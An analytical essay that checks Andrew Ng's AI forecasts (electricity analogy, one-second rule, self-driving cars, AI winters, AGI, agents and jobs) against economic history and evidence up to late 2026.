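# Andrew Ng's "AI is the new electricity" thesis and his record of AI forecasts

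## What Ng means by "AI is the new electricity", and how far the comparison holds

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research project, and the online-course company Coursera, and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in the mid-2010s. By October 2023, when he gave the Stanford talk *The Near Future of AI*, he had founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and was running AI Fund, a studio that builds AI start-ups.

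Ng has used the slogan "AI is the new electricity" since about 2016. He means that AI will change industry after industry, as electric power did about a century ago, and he later drew conclusions about regulation from the comparison. He is claiming both that AI will reach nearly every industry and that it will do so within years. The history of electric power supports the first claim much better than the second.

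### The 2017 talk

Ng set out the argument in a talk on 25 January 2017 at the MSx Future Forum, a discussion series at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. The trade publication Synced reviewed the talk in *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). Ng said electric power had changed transport, farming and health care and replaced steam in manufacturing, and he expected AI to bring "an equally large transformation on many industries".

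His evidence came mostly from his own employer. At Baidu, AI already ran web search and advertising, decided whether to approve consumer loans, and routed the drivers who delivered takeaway meals. Elsewhere, he described financial technology as well on its way to adopting AI, logistics as partway there, and health care as "just at the very beginnings". He had "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI would not transform "in the next several years", and his best counterexample was hairdressing. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) highlighted the "hard time" sentence in its article on his 11 March talk.

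The talk also contained a rule of thumb about tasks that take a second of thought, a forecast of an "eternal spring" for AI and a warning about lost jobs, but its economic argument rests on one technique, supervised learning. Ng attributed almost all of the money that AI was then making to it. In supervised learning, a system is trained on many pairs of input and correct output until it can produce the output for new inputs. Ng calls this "A to B" mapping. In a spam filter, A is an email and B is a yes or no. In online advertising, which he thought was possibly the most lucrative use, A is information about a user and an advertisement, and B is whether the user clicks.

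Ng explained the mechanism with house prices. Given a list of houses with their sizes and sale prices, a program can fit the straight line price = *w* × size + *b*. Training means adjusting *w* and *b* until the predicted prices are as close as possible to the real ones. That line is a single artificial neuron, and a neural network connects many of them. One neuron might use floor area and number of bedrooms to estimate the size of family the house suits, another might use the postcode and the neighbourhood's wealth to estimate school quality, and a last one would combine these estimates into a price. The programmer doesn't have to specify family size or school quality, because training on enough pairs of A and B produces useful intermediate quantities.

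Success then depends on having enough pairs. Ng said that older methods stopped improving after a certain amount of data, while large neural networks kept improving as engineers fed them more. From this he derived the "virtuous circle" of AI. A good product, such as Baidu's voice search, attracts users, their use generates data, and the data improves the product, which attracts more users. Baidu sometimes launched products to collect data rather than to earn revenue. It had trained its speech recognition on 50,000 hours of audio and its face recognition on 200 million images, when the largest datasets in academic papers had perhaps 15 million images. Ng said he had no idea how a team of five or ten people could match that.

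Ng thought talent was even scarcer than data, because each business had to work out its own A and its own B. He told the audience that "you can't just download an open source package" and expect it to solve your problem.

### What electricity did to factories

Economists call technologies of this kind general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) identified three characteristics of such a technology: many industries use it as an input, it has a lot of room to improve, and it makes its users' own research and development more productive, so that they invent new products and ways of working based on it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called the third characteristic "innovational complementarities". Their examples of general-purpose technologies included the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer.

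Ng's talk covers the first two marks well. His tour of industries covers wide use, and his account of data and larger networks addresses improvement. He was much less confident about the third, which came up in his practical advice. Product managers could sketch an ordinary app's screen for their engineers, but a sketch could not specify how accurate a speech recogniser should be. He said companies were still trying to work out "how on earth to organize the work of AI". A similar problem stalled electrification for decades.

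The economic historian Paul David made that delay famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), an essay on why computers had raised measured productivity so little. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* recounts from David's essay that inventors had the light bulb by 1879, but only 3% of homes had electric lighting around the turn of the century. Electric motors first drove manufacturing machinery in the early 1880s, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the electric share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

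The delay was mostly due to the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a central shaft, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who bought electric motors at first kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines, which saved some energy but changed little else. The large gain came from "unit drive", a separate motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop for changes without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise ranked the energy savings below the extra output from each unit of capital and labour. But tearing down the old steam plant didn't pay while it still worked.

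Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after some three decades of growth below 1% a year, and David and Wright found a speed-up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They credit electricity along with other conditions. Power prices fell after about 1914, the end of mass immigration from Europe pushed real hourly wages up by 50 to 70% within a decade, and investment in new plant was high. Anyone who uses the electricity comparison to predict similar gains from AI is also assuming similar conditions.

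Official statistics can also miss the early phase of such a change. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this happens. For example, a firm might have 100 employees and a yearly output worth 100. In the first year, it moves ten people from production to redesigning its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 while the number of employees stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. But those ten people have built something worth, say, 10, which the national accounts leave out. If it were counted, productivity would be unchanged. The next year everyone returns to production, the new procedures work, and output reaches 115. Measured productivity rises by 28% (from 90 to 115), although the true rise is 15% (from 100 to 115). The statistics first understate productivity growth and later overstate it, so the plotted line looks like a J.

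With the correction for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that true US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They count AI among the technologies the model applies to. The J-curve is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses Ng because the statistics look flat, but it could also be used to excuse a technology that never pays off, since the statistics would look the same in its first years.

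### Breadth and speed in 2026

A forecast is right if what it described happened by December 2026 and within the time it allowed, and partly right if only a substantial part of it did. It is wrong if that time passed before the event happened, still open if time remains, and too vague to score if no observation could count against it. Ng's 2017 sentence needs two scores.

The first test of the comparison is how widely AI is used. Later in 2017, at a Silicon Valley conference where Ng repeated the slogan, James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute said that only about 20% of firms had adopted AI, and those only in a few areas, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. He listed health care, education, professional services, travel and construction as the slowest sectors. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that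 half of them used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. Daily use had been 4% in 2023, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*, an article from Ng's DeepLearning.AI. Among users, health-care workers were now one of the groups reporting the largest productivity gains, although Manyika had listed their sector among the slowest to adopt AI.

AI is widely used, but there is less evidence of the transformation Ng predicted. In organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives for a report published in January. Of these, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, 12% reported both, and 22% reported higher costs.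 When PwC surveyed 351 of the same executives again in May and June, the overall results had hardly changed, although about half of the companies had moved between gain, no effect and loss. Kemp also cites studies of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which executives reported minimal effects on productivity over three years.

Ng was partly right about breadth, since AI has reached most kinds of work but transformed few of them. He was wrong about speed. He expected the transformation within "the next several years", but nine years later most large-scale evidence still shows people doing individual tasks faster inside organisations that run much as before.

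Ng should have expected slow adoption from his own comparison. He dated the take-off of modern AI to about 2012, fourteen years ago. Fourteen years after the first factory motors, in the late 1890s, steam still drove nearly everything, so AI is doing well by comparison. Jovanovic (2005) adds in *General Purpose Technologies* that productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electric and computer eras, and that electricity, despite its delays, spread faster and more evenly across sectors than computers did.

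The weak results of 2026 might be the bottom of a J-curve, and the 22% with rising costs would fit that pattern. But the model requires firms to be spending heavily on reorganising themselves, and Gallup interprets its data as showing that many have not yet fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI. Those firms may have barely started down the curve. Still, Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that the share of employees whose organisation had adopted AI rose from 41% to 47% in the second quarter of 2026. All of these figures predate the autumn.

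### Data, talent and downloading a package

The claims about scarcity, however, apply to fewer uses of AI now than they did in 2017. Back then, a company that wanted a system to sort its complaints needed thousands of labelled complaints and an engineer to train a model on them. Now it can rent or download a general model pretrained on a vast body of text and describe the job in plain English. The most common uses among American workers, in Kemp's figures, are writing and editing (51% of users), search or research (49%) and general problem-solving (39%). None of these requires the employer to supply labelled examples.

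Ng had allowed for this possibility when he told a questioner that small companies could not compete in speech or face recognition "unless there's an unexpected technological breakthrough". He also named unsupervised learning and transfer learning as research areas that might reduce the need for data. Pretrained models grew out of those ideas. They learn from raw text without human labels, and what they learn carries over to tasks they were not specifically trained for.

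His point that AI "needs to be customized for your business context" has held up better. Workers who use AI for coding or for automating a process report gains more often (77%) than those who use it for writing (68%) or search (65%), and people who use it for seven or more purposes report gains twice as often as those who use it for one or two. Gallup warns that enthusiasts may find more uses, but the pattern fits the history of factories, where buying the motor was easier than adapting the factory to it. As a forecast, the scarcity claim is partly right, because fitting AI to a business still takes work, although the shortage of labelled data eased for ordinary firms. The virtuous circle is too vague to score, because Ng never said how large an advantage it should give or for how long.

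Ng thought algorithms gave no lasting advantage because the leading groups published everything; of Baidu's own papers he said "we don't hold anything back". That assumption no longer holds, and companies now guard know-how as well as data and talent. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that outside evaluators had found most informative about its research, to remove, in its words, "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

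### Whether AI is a normal technology

The scholarly work closest to Ng's comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" isn't meant to belittle AI. They mean that AI is a tool and not something like a separate species, and they offer this thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Like Ng, they compare AI to electricity, but they disagree with him about how soon its transformative effects will unfold. In a set of slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says this will happen "over decades."

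Critics dispute whether earlier technologies are the right comparison for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, but that it is unclear what work they would move to once machines do mental work too.

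The most serious difficulty with the comparison concerns research. Electricity made inventors in other industries more productive, but it did not design better generators, whereas AI systems now help to build their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study of this effect at Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80%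 of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, even the low figures have no counterpart in the history of the electric motor, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if each gain in speed produces better AI that brings the next gain sooner, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion depends entirely on whether the gains do compound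 in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds after METR's finding, because the slow part of electrification was users reorganizing their work, and faster research does not by itself reorganize an office. But AI can already do some of that reorganizing in software, whereas an electric motor could not draw up plans for a single-storey factory. If models keep improving at the pace METR measured for another two years and the executives PwC surveys still report no gains, AI will have resembled electricity in the way Ng least wanted, with a long delay before the benefits. If the gains arrive within those two years and spread across industries, he will have been right about the scale of the change, though it came several years later than he predicted, and AI will have spread faster than electricity did.

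## Forecasts of what AI could do: the one-second rule, AI winters and AGI

By 2016 Ng had a rule of thumb for judging what AI could do. He made it for Baidu's product managers. Someone else had previously told them to assume that AI could do anything.

### The one-second rule

Ng published the rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016), an article for Harvard Business Review. The rule is that AI can probably automate, "either now or in the near future", any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. In the January 2017 talk, Ng admitted that the rule wrongly included some tasks and wrongly excluded others, but some of Baidu's managers were already looking for one-second tasks.

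Read strictly, the rule covers only quick tasks, so a counterexample must be a quick task that stayed hard for AI, not a long task that AI has learned. Ng himself gave the best one in March 2016, eight months before the article, when he told Carey (2016), in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, about the construction workers outside his office. He said that anyone could see whether a worker was waving a car to stop or to go, but a self-driving car could not. In May 2018, he wrote that "no self-driving team has a realistic roadmap" for reading such gestures reliably.

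The gesture probably stayed hard to interpret because the rule leaves out supervised learning's need for many examples. Millions of people label faces and spam every day, but few record what a man with a shovel meant when he raised his hand. The rule did well where examples were plentiful. In 2017, Ng could already point to a Stanford-led study in which dictating to a phone was three times as fast as typing on it.

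When a questioner asked about longer tasks, Ng described how engineers chain small pieces together. In a self-driving car, one component locates the other cars and the pedestrians, another predicts where they will be in five seconds, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the steering wheel. He expected the engineers' ingenuity to lie in how they combined these pieces. By 2026 a single general model could work through jobs that take a person days and hold "a meaningful conversation", which Ng had told Carey deep learning could not do. He was right about the systems of 2016. The one-second rule is partly right as a forecast about quick tasks, but a manager who still used one second as the limit of what AI can do would now miss most of its uses.

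### Beyond human ability

Ng also expected AI to progress fastest on tasks that humans can already do, for three reasons. Human success proves that a task is possible, whereas predicting the stock market may not be. People can supply the training data, as doctors do when they label scans with diagnoses. And when the system makes a mistake, engineers can ask a person how they would do the task and build that insight into the system. These advantages disappear beyond human level, so Ng said that progress "very often" slows there. He thought such patterns were 80 or 90% reliable.

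The mathematics AI did in 2026 is a demanding test of that claim, because no human could do the tasks. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that in September, OpenAI mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents that found a "singularity" in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

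Work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows the pace of AI progress most clearly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of its model Claude attempted the problem in the summer and failed, but improved a longstanding partial result. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate copies of itself for the checking. Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the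 next day.

Ng's reasons help explain why mathematics did not follow his curve. A proof checker can show whether a model's attempt works even if nobody knows the answer, so it can replace both labelled examples and the human who explains mistakes. Only his feasibility reason still applied, since nobody knew beforehand whether a proof existed. The slowdown claim may still hold in fields where people are the only judges of quality. As a general forecast, it is too vague to score because "very often" allows any number of exceptions, but mathematics is a large one.

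A member of the 2017 audience asked Ng whether AI could create inventions, even patentable ones. He had seen interesting early work on images, but he saw no clear path to AI inventing "a totally new, very complicated system with many pieces". On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of getting the best result from limited resources. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. An algorithm is closer to a machine than a proof is, since other people can run it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation.

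Some of Ng's doubt is still justified. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". People also chose the famous problems that AI then solved. Ng's remark can't be scored either, because he gave no date and spoke only of what he could see in 2017. But it would have been a poor basis for planning the next ten years.

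### Self-driving cars

Ng did give dates for self-driving cars. In early 2016 he argued that buses and shuttles on fixed routes would come first. He expected a large number of them on the road within three years and mass production well under way within five, according to the website Driverless Future. He told the Wall Street Journal that Baidu's shuttles would debut in China by the end of 2018, but that a vehicle that drove like a human would come "not in two years", according to Gardner Business Media's *China’s Baidu to Test Driverless Cars in U.S*. In July 2016 he was more cautious about privately owned cars that earn money as taxis. "I think a couple years would be a very aggressive timeline," he told Vanian (2016), in *Tesla Isn’t the Only Company With Bold Plans for Self-Driving Cars*.

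Ng's shuttle forecast was partly right. Baidu announced in July 2018 that it had built its hundredth Apolong minibus, though mainly for use in enclosed places such as tourist sites. A hundred is not the large number Ng expected by early 2019, and he was also wrong that mass production would be in full swing in 2021.

By then Ng had left Baidu and was promoting Drive.ai, a start-up whose founders included his wife and many of his former Stanford students. His May 2018 post, *Self-driving cars are here*, announced a public service in Frisco, Texas, that would start in July. It would begin with one route between an office park and an entertainment district, with a safety driver in each car. Later a "chaperone" in the passenger seat would replace the driver. Finally, the cars would carry only passengers, and remote operators would provide guidance when a car stopped because its software could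 not determine how to proceed. The cars were bright orange so that pedestrians would recognise them, and had exterior panels to communicate with people on the street.

Thirteen months later, Apple bought Drive.ai, which had already told California labour regulators that it would close and lay off 90 workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple nabs self-driving car tech with Drive.ai acquisition* (2019). The claim was wrong if "here" meant a service that people could rely on.

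The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already attacked the idea behind the orange paint. Ng had told The Verge that instead of building AI to handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick, the industry should work with government to ask people "to be lawful and considerate". Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that the promise had been cars that fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths. If everyone could be trained to behave differently, he wrote, we could end those deaths today without any robots. Brooks treated Ng's position as a sudden retreat, which isn't quite fair, because Ng had told Carey two years earlier that people would have to learn to behave around these cars as they once did around trains. But Brooks's objection is a good one, because a technology that needs the public to change its habits will arrive later than one that doesn't, and Ng's dates left little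 time for that change.

Ng was much more accurate about the form self-driving would take. He wanted driverless cars confined to mapped areas. He also thought full autonomy would be safer than asking a distracted driver to take over, because people need 10 or 15 seconds to regain attention. Waymo, a robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, now operates without drivers in 13 areas of the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It gives more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

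The "pauses" in Aguilar Prieto's title began on 11 November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Driverless Future had objected in 2016 that fixed routes would not protect Ng's shuttles from such "corner cases", because strange situations can arise on any road, even a well-mapped one. Ten years later, roadworks still cause problems for Waymo, the industry's leader.

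### Eternal spring

Disappointment with AI had twice led to an AI winter, a period in which interest and funding fall. In the 2017 talk, Ng said that some disciplines go through a few winters before reaching an "eternal spring", and that AI had now reached it. He compared AI to silicon chips, saying that another material might replace silicon one day but nobody expects to give up the transistor. His reasons were that AI was already creating a great deal of value and that there was a "clear road map" for transforming several industries with supervised learning alone.

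No AI winter has come since Ng's forecast. In 2017 he said AI was driving at least tens of billions of dollars in market value, and perhaps hundreds of billions. Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Because Ng said "eternal", his forecast can never be fully confirmed, but it has been right for nearly ten years.

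Whether he was right for the reason he gave depends on how one classifies language models. In his 2023 course *Generative AI for Everyone*, Ng taught that developers build them with supervised learning, by training them to repeatedly predict the next word. In the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the input A might be "The cat sat on the" and the output B "mat". Every sentence yields several such pairs. Most researchers call this self-supervised learning because the answers come from the text itself.

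On that account, the technique on Ng's road map produced the boom. But the map showed each company training a model on its own data. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving a score. In 2017 Ng described it as mostly in the research phase, but AI companies now use it to train their models to reason, write code and work as agents. So his reason was partly right. He had hoped for "even more breakthroughs", and the growth came largely from them.

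Ng has lately sounded less sure that AI winters are over. His January letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), names unrealistic hype as "one of the few things" that could stop AI's momentum. Hype could create an investment bubble, and disappointment could then make interest collapse, which is how he explains the earlier winters. Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) places the main risk in "the training layer", meaning the companies that spend heavily on building general models. According to The AI Wire's summary of an August interview, *Andrew Ng* (2026), he said such an investment can go bad if a company spends billions on training a model and someone else then releases a comparable one for free.

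Ng has a stake in this, since AI Fund's start-ups benefit when models are cheap, but the financial exposure is real. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so it may be able to afford them. It is too early to tell whether the bubble warning was right.

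### AGI, "many decades away"

In the 2017 talk, Ng said a breakthrough that made AI sentient might come in decades, in hundreds of years or perhaps in thousands, and said, "I really don't know". People sometimes quote this as a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It isn't one, because a machine might do every intellectual task without sentience, which is the capacity to have experiences. The closest he came to discussing AGI at that time was in the Harvard Business Review article, where he saw "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence.

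His later statements concern AGI, which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. After language models revived talk of it, he wrote in *AGI Progress Report* that the field had made one year of progress "in what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". In September 2024 Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024) reported his view that AGI was decades away. "I hope we get there in our lifetime," he said, "but I'm not sure". In late 2025 he told NBC News that training a model was still so complex and manual that current methods would not reach AGI by themselves, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*. In February 2026 he said "we are closer than before, yet many decades away", quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*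 (2026).

Ng has kept his definition of AGI fixed while others have changed theirs, which makes his forecast easier to check. He complains that companies can promise AGI in a year or two only by weakening the definition. A good example is Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI". Fortune (2026) reported that he was responding to a definition of AGI as an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars, and Huang added that the company needn't stay that valuable.

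To settle such claims, Ng's January letter proposed the Turing-AGI Test. The original Turing Test asks whether a computer can pass for a human in a text conversation. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran it, imitating human typing errors helped programs to fool the judges. His own version tests work:

1. A judge designs a job that lasts several days and does not reveal it in advance.
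2. The test subject, an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom.
3. The subject learns the job, does it and receives feedback along the way. A call-centre operator, for instance, would first go through training and then take calls.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Keeping the job secret matters because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of test questions. But the test doesn't match Ng's definition of AGI. His examples of what AGI should manage include learning to drive a truck, which can't be tested through a remote worker's laptop. He also doesn't specify how many judges a system must convince or how many different jobs it must learn. An AI that passed as a call-centre operator would have shown that it can learn one job, which is far short of the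 full range of intellectual tasks.

The nearest existing measurement is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

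The index grades finished products from a fixed set of projects. Ng's test would use an unseen job and also measure how well the AI learns from feedback and deals with people in real time, so it is probably harder. An agent that falls short on almost six projects in ten would presumably fail it. Still, the score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Ng had warned in January that chief executives were assuming more capability "in 1-2 years than any likely reality". On freelance work, at least, he seems to have underestimated how much AI could improve in one year.

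His date for AGI is later than most, though some others also expect it to take decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates fit "decades" but hardly "many decades". The milestone also differs from Ng's because it leaves out truck driving but requires better than ordinary professional work.

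Heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than Ng does. According to The AI Corner, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it in two to five years and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in one to three. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said in January 2026 that AGI would arrive that year, which ends in a few weeks. Both sides have a financial interest in their forecasts. The executives raise money on such expectations, and Ng sells courses to people who must believe that skills will still be worth having.

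Ng's forecast will stay open for a long time, but his argument for it has weakened. The AI Corner reports that in an August interview he gave two examples of what AI could not yet do: write a PhD thesis after the equivalent of five years of study, and learn to drive a truck through unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice. The truck example still holds. The thesis example is weaker, because an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis within three months of the interview, although a doctoral student also has to find a question worth asking. His 2025 point about manual training has weakened faster. If METR is right that AI's own help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the manual part of the work is shrinking.

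## Forecasts about agents and jobs

Ng's AGI forecast may stay open for decades, but his forecast about AI agents had a deadline of the end of 2024. In a letter in the 20 March 2024 issue of The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, he wrote that "AI agent workflows will drive massive AI progress this year", perhaps more than the next generation of general models. In an agentic workflow, a language model works in repeated steps, such as planning, using tools and revising its output, instead of answering once.

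### Four patterns and one programming test

Ng compared the usual way of using a language model to asking someone to type an essay from start to finish without backspacing. In the letter, which DeepLearning.AI also published as *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, he grouped the better methods into four patterns. In reflection, the model examines its own work for ways to improve it. In tool use, it calls on other software, such as web search or a program that runs code. In planning, it works out the steps to a goal, then carries them out. In multi-agent collaboration, several agents split up a job and discuss each other's solutions.

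A small programming job can use all four. Suppose the model has to write a function that finds the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once.

1. The model plans to sort the list, take the second number from the end and test the result.
2. It writes the code and uses a tool to run it on the list 5, 5, 3. The function returns 5, but the right answer is 3.
3. The model reflects on the failed test, sees that the repeated 5 takes both top places, and changes the code to remove duplicates first. The function now returns 3.
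4. A second agent, whose job is to break the code, tries a list containing only the number 7. The function crashes because there is no second number, and the first agent adds a rule for that case.

A model that answered in one pass would have handed in the first version.

Ng's evidence came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded automatically by running tests on each answer. His team collected results from several research groups. In one pass, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems and its successor GPT-4 solved 67.0%, a gain of 19 percentage points. GPT-3.5 in an agentic loop reached "up to 95.1%", a gain of up to 47 points over its single-pass score.

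These figures show that people who used GPT-3.5 in one pass were wasting much of its ability, but not that workflows matter more than models. The 95.1% is the best of several results, and a loop gets more than one try at each problem, which also costs more. Ng gave no figure for GPT-4 in a loop, so readers could not tell how much it would improve on GPT-3.5 in the same workflow. Programming also suits loops unusually well because the computer can run the code and report what failed, which isn't possible with an essay.

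The next generation of models caught up on these short problems. In June 2024, three months after the letter, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92.0% of HumanEval in one pass.

Longer tasks are a better test of Ng's forecast, because repairing a large program requires opening files, making changes and running it again. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), cites a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% on software-engineering benchmarks between 2023 and 2024. Both the models and the workflows around them improved over that period, so the rise alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

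METR's measurements of task length come closer to separating them. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best model was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR ran most of the models in a similar, simple loop, so better models probably account for most of the rise. By late 2026 agents could often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

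Since 2024, AI companies have also blurred the distinction between agents and models by training models to work as agents. Much of what Ng's readers once had to build around a model is now built into it. Ng was right that agents would bring great progress, and he said so when most people still used models in one pass. His comparison of agents with the next generation of models is too vague to score because "perhaps" allows for either outcome, but the evidence favours the models.

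### From "what scares me" to "no AI jobpocalypse"

Agents that can finish longer tasks can do more of the work people are paid to do. At the January 2017 talk, Ng's host asked what scared him about AI, and he answered "definitely the job displacement", according to the transcript from The Singju Post. AI was progressing fastest on things people could already do, so he expected it to compete directly with many people for work. He wondered whether Silicon Valley had created tremendous wealth but "left a lot of people behind", and said the industry should acknowledge the problem.

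Even then, Ng also expected new jobs, "maybe even ones we can't imagine". He had forecast both job losses and new jobs at the CES electronics show three weeks earlier, as Lashinsky (2017) reported in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*.

As a remedy, Ng proposed a conditional basic income in which the government would "pay the unemployed to study". He compared this to the American school and university system, which the country built after machines replaced much of its farm labour. In *The evolution of employment and skills in the age of AI*, a McKinsey Global Institute video from the Aspen Ideas Festival, he said that paying people to study rather than to do nothing would improve their odds of returning to work, and their taxes would then help fund the scheme.

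By May 2026 he was attacking predictions of mass unemployment. "There will be no AI jobpocalypse," Ng (2026) wrote in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, and he called such stories "irresponsible and damaging". He argued that companies were still hiring plenty of software engineers, even though AI had affected software engineering more than any other sector. He also cited a healthy US unemployment rate of 4.3% and argued that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed. He predicted an "AI jobapalooza", with many more good jobs in AI engineering, often at businesses that had previously employed few developers.

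The rest of his case explains why people believe the story anyway. He charged that AI laboratories profit from sounding powerful, and that they can also charge more by comparing their products to salaries. Business software often costs between $100 and $1,000 per user a year, but a company that claims to replace an employee earning $100,000 can make $10,000 look reasonable. He also argued that employers would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit that they hired too many people during the pandemic. These motives are good reasons to distrust announcements, but they aren't evidence of how many jobs AI has removed. A news article in the same issue of The Batch (2026) was more cautious than Ng's letter, concluding that "the jury is still out" on whether AI's productivity gains would reduce or increase overall employment.

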